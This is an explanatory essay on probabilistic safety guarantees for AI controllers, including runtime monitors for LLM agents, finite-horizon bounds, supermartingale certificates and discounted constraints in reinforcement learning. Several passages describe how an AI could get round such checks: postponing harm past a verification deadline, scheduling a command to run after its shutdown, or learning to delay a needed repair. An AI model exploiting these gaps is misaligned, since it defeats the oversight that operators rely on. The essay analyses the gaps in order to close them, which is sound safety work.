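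Suppose the toy grid's shield blocks any action with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of a blackout within three steps. On a strained grid, waiting carries a 1 in 1,000 chance even if the AI cuts off the factories at the next opportunity. The shield blocks waiting, so the AI has to cut off the factories.

A shield's limit applies to each decision, so the total risk can grow with the number of decisions. The shield also needs a rule for states in which every action exceeds the limit. It can allow the least dangerous action, but that action still exceeds the limit. If the shield checks only a few steps ahead, it may also let the AI enter a state where a blackout an hour later is unavoidable.

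### Checks on language-model agents

Researchers have recently tried these methods on LLMs, mostly on a very small scale. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, put small open models in charge of simple simulated tasks. In one, the player crosses a frozen lake of 16 squares, four of them holes, and moves in the intended direction only a third of the time. Their program describes the current state in a prompt, treats the model's answer as its action and repeats this for every state the model can reach. The model checker Storm then calculates the exact probability of failure. The LLMs generally did worse than policies trained by reinforcement learning. The guarantee covers only models that always give the same answer to the same prompt and have no memory of earlier steps, and few agents in real use meet both conditions.

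*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) checks the text itself. Each state is a piece of text, and each step adds a token (a word or part of a word). The method follows only the likeliest tokens at each step, stopping once they cover 80 per cent of the probability or number 15, to keep the number of states manageable. Looking five tokens ahead with Mistral-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, produced around 260,000 states and took more than 13 hours.

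The reported 3.65 per cent chance that the model would continue "The player won because" with text that leaned male is not an upper bound, because it leaves out the text that was not examined. If each step covers only 80 per cent of the probability, five steps can leave two-thirds of it unexamined. A sound bound would have to count all the unexamined text as harmful, which could raise the figure to about 70 per cent.

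Wang and colleagues model an agent's observed behaviour rather than the LLM itself. They record 30 trial runs of the agent on each task and reduce every moment to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. They then count how often one combination of facts follows another to build a small Markov model. While the agent works, the model checker PRISM calculates how likely it is to stay safe from its current state, and a monitor intervenes if that probability is too low.

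They tested the monitor on a simulated household agent that ran on GPT-4o-mini. The table converts their thresholds into the predicted probability of harm above which the monitor intervenes.

| Monitor intervenes above | Response | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| never | none | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| 0.7 | stop the agent | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| 0.5 | stop the agent | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| 0.3 | stop the agent | 5.2% | 20.3% |
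| 0.1 | stop the agent | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| 0.1 | warn the agent | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest setting prevented most of the unsafe runs, but the agent finished only about a sixth as many tasks as it did without a monitor. Adding a warning to the agent's prompt preserved most of the completed tasks, but about a third of the unsafe runs still occurred. In a separate driving test, the monitor raised false alarms on none of the safe drives at a harm threshold of 0.7, on 75 per cent of them at 0.5, and on all of them at 0.3.

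These thresholds are at least 100,000 times looser than the grid fleet's, and the estimates behind them are rough. Wang and colleagues calculate that estimates from the household models would need at least 530 runs, and in some cases 100,000, to be within 0.1 of the true probability with 95 per cent confidence. They present the 30 runs as a test of whether the warnings are useful, not as a certification. The main household check also has no deadline, since it concerns the probability that the agent never reaches an unsafe state.

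*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta et al., 2026) describes a stricter monitor. Before an agent uses a tool, the monitor calculates an upper bound on the probability that doing so would break a security rule, given everything the agent has done so far. Suppose a classifier gives one message a 0.45 probability of containing confidential information and another a 0.25 probability, and the agent wants to send a summary of both to an outside service. A monitor that checks each message separately and blocks only those above 0.5 would let both through. But the probability that at least one is confidential could be as high as 0.7, depending on how the two are related. The new monitor assumes this worst case, so it blocks the summary if its limit is 0.5.

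Exact calculation becomes too slow as the number of uncertain facts grows, so Solko-Breslin and colleagues use a faster approximation that can overstate the risk but never understate it. They report a better balance between security and usefulness than earlier monitors on their benchmarks. The bound depends on the classifiers' error rates staying the same when someone tries to fool them, which the researchers assume without testing. It also covers only the next action. Wang and colleagues look further ahead, but their estimates could be wrong in either direction.

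*Toward Safe LLM Agents* found no other study of probabilistic safety among those it reviewed. It mentions one outside its selection, AgentGuard, which learns a model of the agent while the agent runs. No published check of an LLM agent described here comes close to covering a year of operation at a threshold of 10⁻⁶.

### Short periods and fresh proofs

Shortening the period makes the problem easier. Dalrymple and colleagues propose running an AI for a limited time, after which it shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless it has passed verification again. They also recommend watching for signs that the world model is wrong and disabling the AI if they appear. They want a trustworthy backup system to take over, since switching off a controller can be dangerous, for example when it is driving a car in traffic. Dalrymple's thesis for ARIA describes the backup as a policy that performs less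 well but stays safe in a wider range of situations.

Shortening the period alone doesn't reduce the yearly risk. To meet the grid fleet's limit with equal daily bounds, each day's threshold must be about 2.7 × 10⁻⁹, and 365 such proofs on an unchanged model establish roughly what one yearly proof would. Shorter periods help because the model can be updated with new information. Each morning's model can include a line that failed overnight and the day's weather forecast, so it needs to cover fewer possibilities than a model made in January for the whole year.

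Very short periods add risk, because each failed verification means handing the grid to the control room and later handing it back. Suppose that one verification in ten fails and each of the two handovers carries a 10⁻⁸ chance of a catastrophe. With daily periods, the handovers would add a risk of about 7 × 10⁻⁷ a year, which is most of the fleet's limit. With hourly periods, they would add about 17 times the limit. A day might be a reasonable choice for the grid, while a system that is easy to stop and restart could use much shorter periods.

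### Harm that arrives after the deadline

A bound on harm within *T* steps does not cover harm that occurs after step *T*, even if an action the AI took before then caused it. Suppose the AI can also respond to a strained grid by overloading a transformer. This returns the grid to normal at once and keeps the factories running, but there is a 1 in 100 chance that the transformer fails exactly a day later and blacks out the area.

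An AI that starts the day on a normal grid and always chooses this option would overload a transformer about 2.4 times a day. None of the resulting blackouts would happen until the next day, so the verifier would correctly calculate a blackout probability of zero for the day. But the chance that the day's decisions lead to a blackout is about 2.3 per cent, nine times the daily risk from the AI that always waits.

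Training an AI to perform well within the bound would make this worse, because the harm from overloading comes after the period the bound covers. If transformers failed an hour after an overload instead of a day, such an AI could learn to avoid overloading them until 11 p.m. and then do so freely until midnight. An agent that writes software could get around the deadline even more easily by scheduling a command to run after its shutdown. Discounting gives later harm less weight instead of ignoring it after a fixed date, but it still undercounts harm that takes a long time to arrive.

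Verifying the AI again each morning doesn't fix this. If the world model doesn't record damage to transformers, the proof will succeed every day. If it does, the proof will fail on the second morning and the operators will shut the AI down, but the transformer will still be damaged.

### Ending where a backup is safe

The repair is to limit where the AI may leave the world when its period ends. Call a state recoverable if the backup policy, starting from there, keeps the probability of harm at or below some small number ε. The specification then becomes

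$$P_{\ge 1-\delta}\,[\,\neg\text{harm}\ U^{=T}\ \text{recoverable}\,]$$

This means that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no harm happens before step *T* and the system is in a recoverable state at step *T*. If the AI meets this bound and the backup then takes over, the total probability of harm is at most δ + ε, because harm requires either the AI's part or the backup's part to fail.

The model checker works backwards as before, but starts by giving every recoverable state at the horizon a probability of 0 and every other state a probability of 1. It can get a tighter result by starting instead with the backup's actual probability of harm from each state. Each overloaded transformer that the control room can't repair in time adds 0.01 to the probability of a later blackout. The model checker then calculates the true probability of harm for the AI that overloads transformers, about 2.3 per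 cent, and the verifier rejects that AI.

The end condition also lets the operators link one period to the next. Dalrymple wants ARIA's certificates to have the form "if condition *A* holds at time *t*₀, the probability of condition *B* at time *t*₁ lies within a certain range". Today's certificate can show that the grid will probably be recoverable at midnight, and tomorrow's can start from any recoverable state. The verifier works on tomorrow's certificate while today's is still in force. If verification succeeds, the AI continues, and if it fails, the control room takes over at midnight from a state that today's proof covered. The failure probabilities of the daily certificates add up over the year.

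A handover can also come early, if a monitor finds at three in the afternoon that the grid isn't behaving as the model predicted. To prepare for that, the specification would have to require a recoverable state at every step, not just the last one. This would rule out some useful actions, such as a line repair that might leave part of the grid without a spare for an hour, even if the grid would almost certainly be back to normal by midnight.

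The definition of "recoverable" depends on what the backup can do. A delivery robot can park in its shed, where it is unlikely ever to hurt anyone, so ε can be tiny. A power grid has no such resting state. If it has a catastrophic blackout about once in 50 years under the control room, then over unlimited time a blackout is almost certain from any starting state, and no state would be recoverable. A grid specification could instead call a state recoverable if the control room's risk from there is at most ε higher than if it had been running the grid all along. The proof that the robot will stay harmless in its shed has to cover all future time, so it can't work backwards from a last step.

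## Writing a bound with no end date

When a process has no last step for a proof to work back from, as with the delivery robot in its shed, engineers look for a property that no single step can destroy. If the property holds at the start and every step preserves it, it holds forever, so checking an arbitrary step is enough to cover unlimited time.

### Regions the system never leaves

An invariant set is a region of states that the system can't leave once it is inside, whatever disturbance occurs. Let Ω be the region, *W* the set of possible disturbances and *f*(*x*, *w*) the state that follows *x* under disturbance *w*. The condition is

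$$x\in\Omega\ \text{and}\ w\in W\ \Longrightarrow\ f(x,w)\in\Omega .$$

If every permitted starting state lies inside Ω and every harmful state lies outside it, harm never happens in the model.

The frequency of a power grid gives a one-dimensional example. Let *x* be the deviation from 50 hertz. Suppose the control system removes a fifth of the deviation in each step, while changes in demand push it by up to 0.02 hertz either way:

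$$x_{t+1}=0.8\,x_t+w_t,\qquad |w_t|\le 0.02 .$$

If the deviation is now at most 0.1 hertz, the next deviation is at most 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.02 = 0.1 hertz, so the range from −0.1 to 0.1 hertz is invariant. If the harm event is a deviation of 0.5 hertz, a grid that starts in this range never reaches it. With disturbances of up to 0.11 hertz, the smallest invariant range would extend to 0.55 hertz, and a long run of disturbances in one direction could cause the harm.

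With more variables, it is easier to describe the region by a function. Prajna (2005), in *Optimization-Based Methods for Nonlinear and Hybrid Systems Verification*, called such a function a barrier certificate. It is zero or negative at every starting state, positive at every harmful state, and not increasing at any point where it equals zero. These conditions are meant to stop any trajectory from crossing from one side to the other, but they are not quite sufficient. In one of Prajna's counterexamples, the state moves steadily along a line from −1 into a harmful region that begins at 1. The function *x*³ meets all three conditions, the third because its curve is flat at zero, but the system is unsafe. Prajna excludes such cases by also requiring a non-zero slope wherever the function equals zero.

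### A number that does not rise on average

An invariant set requires a largest possible disturbance. Many models don't have one, and Prajna noted that worst-case analysis of random systems usually ends with the conclusion that they are unsafe. For these systems he used a function whose average value doesn't rise, which mathematicians call a supermartingale. A supermartingale certificate is a function *V* of the state with three properties:

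- *V* is never negative.
- *V* is at least 1 in every harmful state.
- From any state that isn't harmful, the average value of *V* after one step is no higher than its value now.

The probability of ever reaching harm is then at most the value of *V* at the start. To prove this, let τ be the first step at which harm happens, and freeze the system from then on. The average of *V* over the frozen system never rises, so for any number of steps *T*,

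$$V(x_0)\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}\big[V(x_{\min(\tau,T)})\big]\ \ge\ \Pr(\tau\le T).$$

The second inequality holds because *V* is at least 1 on the runs that have reached harm and at least 0 on the others. Since the bound holds for every *T*, the probability of ever reaching harm is also at most *V*(*x*₀). This is a case of Ville's inequality, by which the probability that a non-negative supermartingale ever reaches a given level is at most its starting value divided by that level.

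Suppose an AI manages a hospital's store of emergency power. In each step the store gains one unit with probability 0.9 or loses one with probability 0.1, and harm occurs if it runs out. Let *V* = 9⁻ˣ, where *x* is the number of units, so an empty store has *V* = 1. A gain divides *V* by 9 and a loss multiplies it by 9, so the average after one step is 0.9 × *V*/9 + 0.1 × 9*V* = *V*. Because *V* does not rise on average, the chance that it ever reaches 1 is at most its starting value. A hospital that starts with seven units therefore has at most a 9⁻⁷ chance of ever running out, about 2 in 10 million. The bound can hold with no end date because the store tends to grow, so the hazard falls towards zero.

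For a known distribution of starting states, Prajna gives a version in which only the average starting value has to be low, and that average could be low even if one starting state, such as a winter evening, is dangerous. In his theorem, a trajectory also ends when it leaves the modelled region, and leaving doesn't count as harm. A specification writer should count it as harm, since the model can't describe what happens outside that region.

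### Noise without a limit

The hospital's bound depends on the store having unlimited capacity. If the store can hold at most ten units, a full store can't gain another, so the average value of *V* rises slightly at each step when the store is full. The bound then fails, because ten losses in a row can happen at any time, and with no end date the store is certain to run out eventually.

If random disturbances can be of any size, almost any system that has to stay within fixed limits will eventually leave them. Engineers often model disturbances with the normal distribution, which allows pushes of any size. If the frequency disturbance had a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.02 hertz, a single push from 50 hertz to a harmful deviation would have a probability below 10⁻¹³⁷. Because the probability of such a push is never zero, harm is certain over unlimited time, and any valid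 certificate must have a value of at least 1 everywhere. The chance of harm within a year would still be below 10⁻⁴⁵.

*Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2020) claimed that a suitable controller could keep a system safe with probability 1 under continuous random noise. In 2023, So, Clark and Fan disputed such guarantees for a common type of barrier function. A controller that can push arbitrarily hard near the boundary of the safe region might overcome the noise, but real controllers have limits, such as the maximum output of a power station.

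The usual solution is to let *V* rise by a small amount *c* per step on average. The same proof then gives

$$\Pr(\text{harm within }T\text{ steps})\ \le\ V(x_0)+cT .$$

With a starting value of 10⁻⁶ and *c* = 10⁻⁹, the bound after a million steps is 10⁻⁶ + 10⁻³, or about 1 in 1,000, and almost all of it comes from the rise. After about a billion steps the bound reaches 1 and is useless. If the grid fleet's model advances in six-minute steps and half of the yearly limit of 10⁻⁶ goes to the starting value, *c* can be at most 5.7 × 10⁻¹².

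For the ten-unit store, *c* is 0.8 × 9⁻¹⁰, or 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. If the store starts full, the bound for a year of 87,600 steps is 2.0 × 10⁻⁵, close to the true probability of 1.8 × 10⁻⁵. For the toy grid whose AI always waits, we can assign 0 to a normal grid, 0.0011 to a strained grid and 1 to a blackout, with *c* = 0.000011. The bound for a day of 240 steps is then 0.0026, which matches the model checker's result. For a year it is 0.96, while the true probability is 0.62. The bound becomes less accurate over long periods because it adds *c* at every step, even though some runs have already ended in harm.

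The relaxed certificate still needs an end date, but that date is easy to change. An engineer who has checked the certificate once can find the bound for any period by multiplying, whereas the model checker repeats its averaging once for every step.

### From Kushner to neural networks

These bounds come from control theory. In the 1960s the mathematician Harold Kushner adapted Lyapunov functions, which prove that a system returns to rest by showing that some energy-like quantity *V* always falls. In a random system *V* sometimes rises, so Kushner, in *Stochastic Stability and the Design of Feedback Controls*, required only that it not rise on average, and derived the bound on the probability that it ever reaches a given level. He also showed that if the *n*th power of *V* doesn't rise on average either, the bound can be tightened by raising it to the power *n*. A starting value of 0.1 gives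 a bound of 10 per cent, or 10⁻⁶ if the sixth power doesn't rise on average.

Kushner's worked examples show the effect of persistent noise. In one, the noise shrinks as the system approaches its resting point, and the system settles there with probability 1. In another, the noise is constant, and he bounds the system's behaviour only until it first reaches a region around the resting point. Kushner (1966), in *Finite time stochastic stability and the analysis of tracking systems*, gave bounds for fixed periods. Santoyo, Dutreix and Coogan (2019), in *Verification and Control for Finite-Time Safety of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Functions*, used the relaxed condition to design controllers that keep the probability of leaving a safe region below a user-chosen limit.

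Kushner warned that much depended on finding suitable functions, and he had no general way to find them. Prajna's program searches for them by starting from a polynomial with unknown coefficients and rewriting each condition as a requirement that some expression be a sum of squares, which can't be negative. An optimiser then chooses the coefficients that make the polynomial's starting value as small as possible. He described this as the first computational method that gives a verifiable upper bound on the probability of reaching harm. A higher-degree polynomial can give a tighter bound but takes longer to find, and the system itself must be described by polynomials. *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates*, by Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas, brought the worst-case and probabilistic methods together.

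Neural networks can represent a much wider range of functions. *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2021) uses one as the certificate. A common method alternates between a learner, which trains the network to satisfy the conditions at sampled states, and a verifier, which checks the conditions over the whole region. The verifier typically divides the region into small cells and bounds the network's output on each. If a cell fails, the learner trains on it and the verifier checks again. Mistakes by the learner can slow the process but can't produce a false guarantee, provided the verifier is correct.

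In *Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales*, Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2024) later widened the range of goals to include omega-regular properties, which describe endless runs. For a grid, one such property might be that every strained period eventually ends.

### Experiments in 2025 and 2026

The newest experiments still use small systems. Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, certify that a system reaches a goal before it reaches harm. They build the conditions for this guarantee into training, so a training error of zero proves the conditions hold in every cell. The method works for systems with up to five variables, and they report that it outperforms earlier approaches. The 2025 work that supplied their theorem had only two-variable examples.

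The main obstacle is the number of cells. Dividing each variable into ten ranges gives 100,000 cells for five variables and 10 billion for ten. Kong and colleagues reduce the number by splitting only the worst cells and merging others, but their method is still practical only up to about five variables.

For larger systems they train on random states instead, which works for at least ten variables. The guarantee is then "probably approximately correct", meaning that, with high confidence, the conditions hold in all but a small share of the states. This is weaker than the sound bound that Dalrymple and colleagues put at level 9 of their scale. The share is measured over the states the researchers sampled, not the states the system visits. If the exceptions include the states that come before a storm blackout, the system may pass through them in every storm.

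*LUCID* (2025) constructs certificates from recorded data. In two tests on systems with two variables, it used 1,000 samples to certify that the system avoids harm for five steps, which would be half an hour on the grid. The bound covers only the distribution estimated from those samples and may not hold if the true distribution differs.

A single certificate can also cover a range of possible models. *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (Mallik and Žikelić, 2026) treats each unknown number in the model as an extra state variable that never changes. In its running example, a controller tries to move a point along a line from about 2 to at least 90 with probability at least 0.9, while two unknown parameters between −1 and 1 affect each step. Success is impossible for some values. If both are −1, even the strongest action moves the point backwards by 0.15 a step on average. The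 paper's algorithm searches for the parameter values at which a controller can succeed and produces a formula for the controller in terms of those values. Mallik and Žikelić tested it on random walks of this sort. For the grid, this method could replace a guessed failure rate with a range, though each unknown adds a dimension to the problem.

| Experiment | State variables | Period | Where the conditions hold |
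|---|---|---|---|
| LUCID | 2 | 5 steps | in a model estimated from 1,000 samples |
| Kong and colleagues, with cells | up to 5 | until the goal | every state |
| Kong and colleagues, with samples | at least 10 | until the goal | all but a small share of states |
| Mallik and Žikelić, running example | 1, plus 2 unknown parameters | unlimited | every state and every parameter value in the region |

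The certificates are also tiny. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) compared networks with five to ten neurons per hidden layer. A network with a single layer couldn't verify the more complex systems, and the network size needed depended more on how the system behaves than on its number of variables. Grids switch abruptly when a line trips, so they would probably need larger networks, which are harder to check. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) examined networks made up of many flat pieces. Listing the pieces took most of the computing time, and the time grew with their number.

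In ARIA's revised thesis, Ammann argues that a closed-form proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may not be tractable, and recommends neural certificates because they take far less computation to check than to find. Written proofs are easier to check than to find, but a neural certificate is valid only if its conditions hold at every state, and showing that they do takes much more computation as variables are added.

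### Checking a certificate while the system runs

Even a valid certificate depends on its world model. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) describes a monitor that tests a certificate against events as they happen. A single rise in *V* doesn't disprove the certificate, which limits only how *V* changes on average. The monitor therefore simulates a gambler who bets that *V* will rise more than the certificate allows. If the certificate is right, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the gambler's wealth is unlikely to grow large. The monitor raises an alarm if that wealth passes a set level.

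The hospital's store, without a size limit, shows how such bets could work. The monitor starts with a wealth of 1, doubles it whenever the store loses a unit, and reduces it by a ninth whenever the store gains one. If losses have probability 0.1, as the certificate assumes, the average wealth stays at 1, since 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 100 is then at most 1 per cent, however long the monitor runs.

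If losses really have probability 0.2, the wealth grows by about 4.5 per cent a step and typically passes 100 after about 100 steps, or ten hours. The alarm matters because the chance that a store of seven units ever runs out is then 6 in 100,000, almost 300 times the certified figure.

A monitor of this kind can't detect a mistake that shows up only in the disaster itself. If the model omits a software fault that has a 10⁻⁷ probability per step of emptying the store at once, the bets will look normal until the fault occurs.

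### The distance to a power grid

The number of cells grows exponentially with the size of the grid, as a model checker's states do. With only one variable for each of the fleet's 1,000 areas and ten ranges per variable, there would be 10¹⁰⁰⁰ cells, compared with 100,000 for a system of five variables. Engineers would need to certify areas separately and account for the power that flows between them.

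Mallik and Žikelić's running example asks for 90 per cent success, which allows one run in ten to fail. A failure probability of one in a million is a much stricter requirement. To prove it, a certificate must be a million times higher in harmful states than at the start, and the verifier's bounds must be accurate enough to preserve that difference. Their method also assumes a controller that acts only on the current state, so it would not directly cover an AI that remembers earlier conversations with the control room.

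Even with enough computing power, a strict bound for all time is probably the wrong goal for a grid, because storms and equipment failures will keep happening. Dalrymple asked for "finite-horizon safety guarantees" when he set out how ARIA's programme would train AI policies. A relaxed certificate provides those.

The strict version is more useful for the backup that takes over at the end of a fixed period. If *V* is a certificate for the backup policy, every state where *V* is at most ε is recoverable, because the backup's chance of ever causing harm from there is at most ε. For the delivery robot, *V* might depend only on battery charge, speed and distance from the shed. Today's methods can handle a certificate with three variables, provided the disturbances stop once the robot is parked.

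## Why discounted constraints understate distant catastrophe

Developers use certificates and model checkers to verify trained policies. They often add a safety limit during training too, since an agent that has learned to avoid harm is more likely to pass verification. The usual limit gives less weight to harm that occurs later, even though it looks like a harm bound. For a catastrophe that can happen only once, this weighting can leave the limit with no effect after a few days of operation.

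### How constrained reinforcement learning works

In reinforcement learning, designers can discourage harm by subtracting a penalty from the agent's reward, but the right penalty is hard to guess. In *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), Achiam, Held and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a wide circle without leaving a safe zone. With a penalty of 1, the robot mostly ignored the zone, and with a penalty of 5, it never learned to earn any reward.

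Constrained reinforcement learning replaces the penalty with a limit. Achiam and colleagues credit the framework, the constrained Markov decision process, to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. It adds a cost to each step, alongside the reward. The agent then maximises its expected reward subject to

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c_t\Big]\le d .$$

Here *c*ₜ is the cost at step *t*, *d* is the limit, and γ is the discount factor, a number slightly below 1. At γ = 0.99, each step of delay reduces the weight of a cost by 1 per cent.

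Achiam and colleagues' algorithm changes the policy in small steps so that it can predict the new policy's cost from data gathered under the old one, and it computes the penalty itself. In their simulated tasks, it kept the cost close to the limit. Researchers still start from the same formulation. For example, *LOCU* (2026), a method for handling several cost limits at once, uses it unchanged.

### From discounted cost to a probability of harm

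Suppose that harm can happen only once, at step τ, and costs 1, while everything else costs nothing. The constraint then becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[\gamma^{\tau}]\le d ,$$

where γ^τ counts as zero on runs without harm.

This can be read as a probability by imagining that the run ends with probability 1 − γ after each step. The chance that the imaginary run is still going at step *t* is γᵗ, so the left side is the probability that harm happens before it ends. At γ = 0.99 the imaginary run lasts 100 steps on average, or ten hours on the grid. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, 2019) gives this equivalence for rewards, but its derivation contains a stray factor of 1 − γ. The stray factor doesn't change which policy maximises a reward, but copying it into a limit would make the limit wrong by a factor of 100 at γ = 0.99.

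A specification needs the probability of harm by a definite step *T*. Harm at or before step *T* has a weight of at least γᵀ, so

$$\Pr(\tau\le T)\ \le\ \frac{d}{\gamma^{T}} .$$

The table applies this to a limit of 10⁻⁴ with γ = 0.99.

| Step | Time on the grid | Weight of harm at that step | Highest probability of harm by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 hour | 0.90 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 100 | 10 hours | 0.37 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
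| 240 | 1 day | 0.09 | 1.1 × 10⁻³ |
| 500 | 50 hours | 0.0066 | 0.015 |
| 1,000 | 100 hours | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ | no limit |

In the last row the division gives 2.3, which doesn't restrict the probability of harm because no probability can exceed 1. A better proof wouldn't help, because an agent that is certain to cause a catastrophe at step 1,000 has a discounted cost of 4.3 × 10⁻⁵, less than half the limit. The constraint allows a certain catastrophe at any step from 917 onwards, which is a little under four days into the run.

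Counting the harm again at every step after the catastrophe, as if it never ended, makes the discounted total up to 100 times larger. A catastrophe that is certain to happen at step 1,375 or later still satisfies the constraint.

A smaller *d* would work in principle. Paternain and colleagues prove that a discounted limit keeps a system safe up to a chosen step *T* if the designer multiplies the limit by γᵀ. To limit the grid fleet's risk to 10⁻⁶ over a year of 87,600 steps, *d* would have to be about 10⁻³⁸⁸, which ordinary computer arithmetic rounds to zero. The designer could also raise γ to 0.999992, so that harm a year away keeps about half its weight, but this makes the agent much harder to train.

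### An agent that postpones harm

Suppose one copy of the grid AI detects a fault in a transformer. If it takes the transformer out of service, engineers can repair it in an hour, but the switching has a 1 in 1,000 chance of blacking out the area immediately. If the AI does nothing, the transformer will certainly fail at step 1,000 and black out the area. The limit is again 10⁻⁴.

| Choice | Probability of a blackout | Discounted cost | Within the limit? |
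|---|---|---|---|
| Repair now | 0.001 | 0.001 | no |
| Repair after 23 hours | 0.001 | 0.000099 | yes |
| Never repair | 1 | 0.000043 | yes |

The constraint rules out an immediate repair but permits a blackout that is certain to happen, and the reward also favours skipping the repair. Suppose the area brings in a steady income that stops during the repair and ends permanently with the blackout. Repairing after 23 hours gives up about 1 per cent of the discounted income, while losing everything after step 1,000 gives up 0.004 per cent, so an agent that maximises discounted income never makes the repair. The agent doesn't need to understand discounting, since training favours whichever policy scores best within the limit.

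Developers normally apply the limit only from the start of a run. Applying it again at every step causes a different problem. The plan "repair in 23 hours" passes at every step before 770, so the AI can adopt it each time and keep postponing the repair. From step 770, fewer than 23 hours remain before the failure and no plan passes, including the repair that would still prevent the blackout.

Achiam and colleagues add to each step's cost a learned model's estimate of the probability that the agent will enter an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps, which helps a little. With an accurate forecast 100 steps ahead, the AI that never repairs would start incurring costs at step 900, and its discounted cost would be about 75 times the limit. But the AI could still wait 23 hours before repairing, and the constraint would still allow a transformer to fail after 2,000 steps.

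### Why researchers discount anyway

One reason to discount is that it makes the estimate of future cost unique. A learning algorithm estimates the future cost of a state from its estimates for the states that follow. If a delivery robot stays parked in its shed forever at no further cost, the next state is always the shed. Without discounting, the shed's value only has to equal itself, so any number works. With a discount factor of 0.99, the value must equal 0.99 times itself, so it must be zero. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general result that the discounted equation has exactly one bounded solution.

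Discounting also makes learning steadier, because the agent doesn't have to trace a noisy outcome back through thousands of earlier actions. In Achiam and colleagues' analysis, the most that one update can overshoot the limit grows with 1/(1 − γ)². Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999992 multiplies that factor by about 1.6 million.

Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) show in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* how much discounting can weaken a guarantee. They trained simulated robots under a constraint that, without discounting, keeps the probability of harm per episode at or below a chosen target. They found that discounting worked better in practice and derived a formula for the guarantee that remains. With their discount factor of 0.99, the upper bound on the probability of harm is 3 for a humanoid robot with a 10 per cent target and 500-step episodes, and 115 for a drone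 with a 5 per cent target and 1,000-step episodes. Since no probability exceeds 1, these bounds guarantee nothing. The robots behaved much more safely than the bounds suggest, and Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that the theory is loose. A tighter constraint would restore the guarantee but make the agent more cautious.

Discounting is also defensible when the imaginary coin toss is real. If a run really has a 1 per cent chance of ending at each step, and no harm can occur after it ends, the discounted cost is exactly the probability of harm. Those conditions might hold for a robot on a short errand, but not for a grid fleet that runs all year.

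### Alternatives to discounting harm

The simplest fix is to discount success instead of harm. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* defines a value that gives a reward when the system first reaches a safe base without breaking a rule, with smaller rewards for later arrivals. This value can't exceed the true probability of arriving safely, so a policy that scores at least 0.999 has at least a 99.9 per cent chance of success. But at γ = 0.99, a trip that takes 100 steps scores at most 0.37 however safe it is, so requiring a score like 0.999 would reject most useful policies.

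Another option is to fix the horizon and stop discounting. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Subramanian and Paternain, 2023) limits the expected share of unsafe steps in an episode to δ/(*T* + 1), where *T* + 1 is the number of steps. The expected number of unsafe steps is then at most δ, and so is the probability of at least one. The limit may also reject a policy whose harm probability is acceptable, because a blackout that lasts ten steps counts as ten unsafe steps. As with any fixed horizon, the system must also be in a recoverable state when the period ends.

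*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that such guarantees are easy to misread. Its algorithm limits the expected cost of an episode "with probability at least 1 − 2δ". This is the probability that every policy the algorithm tries during learning meets the limit on average. A single run can still exceed the limit, so quoting 2δ as the chance of harm would be a mistake.

#### A remaining budget

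Some methods give the agent a cost budget and include the unspent part in the state, so that the agent can grow more careful as the budget shrinks. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) counts whole units of damage and shows that an agent that can see how many units remain needs no other record of past damage. *Saute RL* (2022) aims to keep the total cost within budget on every run, not only on average. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) reports that including the remaining budget in the state is often crucial for limits on average cost too, and that adjusting the starting budget during training can reduce violations.

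A budget doesn't remove the incentive to postpone harm if costs are discounted, as they are in *Saute RL* and in the general definition in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024). At γ = 0.99, the unused budget grows by about 1 per cent a step relative to current costs. A budget of 10⁻⁴ reaches 1 at step 917, and the agent can then cause a catastrophe with a cost of 1 without exceeding the budget.

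Without discounting, any budget below 1 forbids the catastrophe on every run. No system can meet that requirement where harm always has some chance, as on a power grid. Cost budgets therefore suit damage that comes in small amounts. For a rare catastrophe, the budget should count probabilities of harm, like the account that blocks a dispatch command once the year's allowance of 10⁻⁶ is used up.

Learning from experience how large a budget a task needs is also difficult when the damage is rare. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes a 2022 method by Castellano and colleagues that can do this with a known number of samples. The method assumes that every possible event has at least some minimum probability, which could be no higher than one in a billion if a fault that rare were possible.

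#### Average cost

*IPO* (2019), a method for training under constraints, allows limits on the average cost per step as well as on discounted cost. Average limits suit recurring harms that people can recover from. For a fleet that takes one step every six minutes, a limit of one blackout in a million years is an average of about 1.1 × 10⁻¹¹ blackouts per step, and postponing a blackout within the averaging period doesn't change the average. But if the agent runs forever, a harm that happens once has a long-run average cost of zero, so an average-cost limit would allow certain extinction.

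### Limiting the probability itself

Chen and colleagues also train agents directly on the probability that a whole episode stays safe. Their basic method learns about safety only from fully safe episodes. An improved version estimates, at each step, the chance of staying safe until the end, so it also learns from the safe part of a failed episode.

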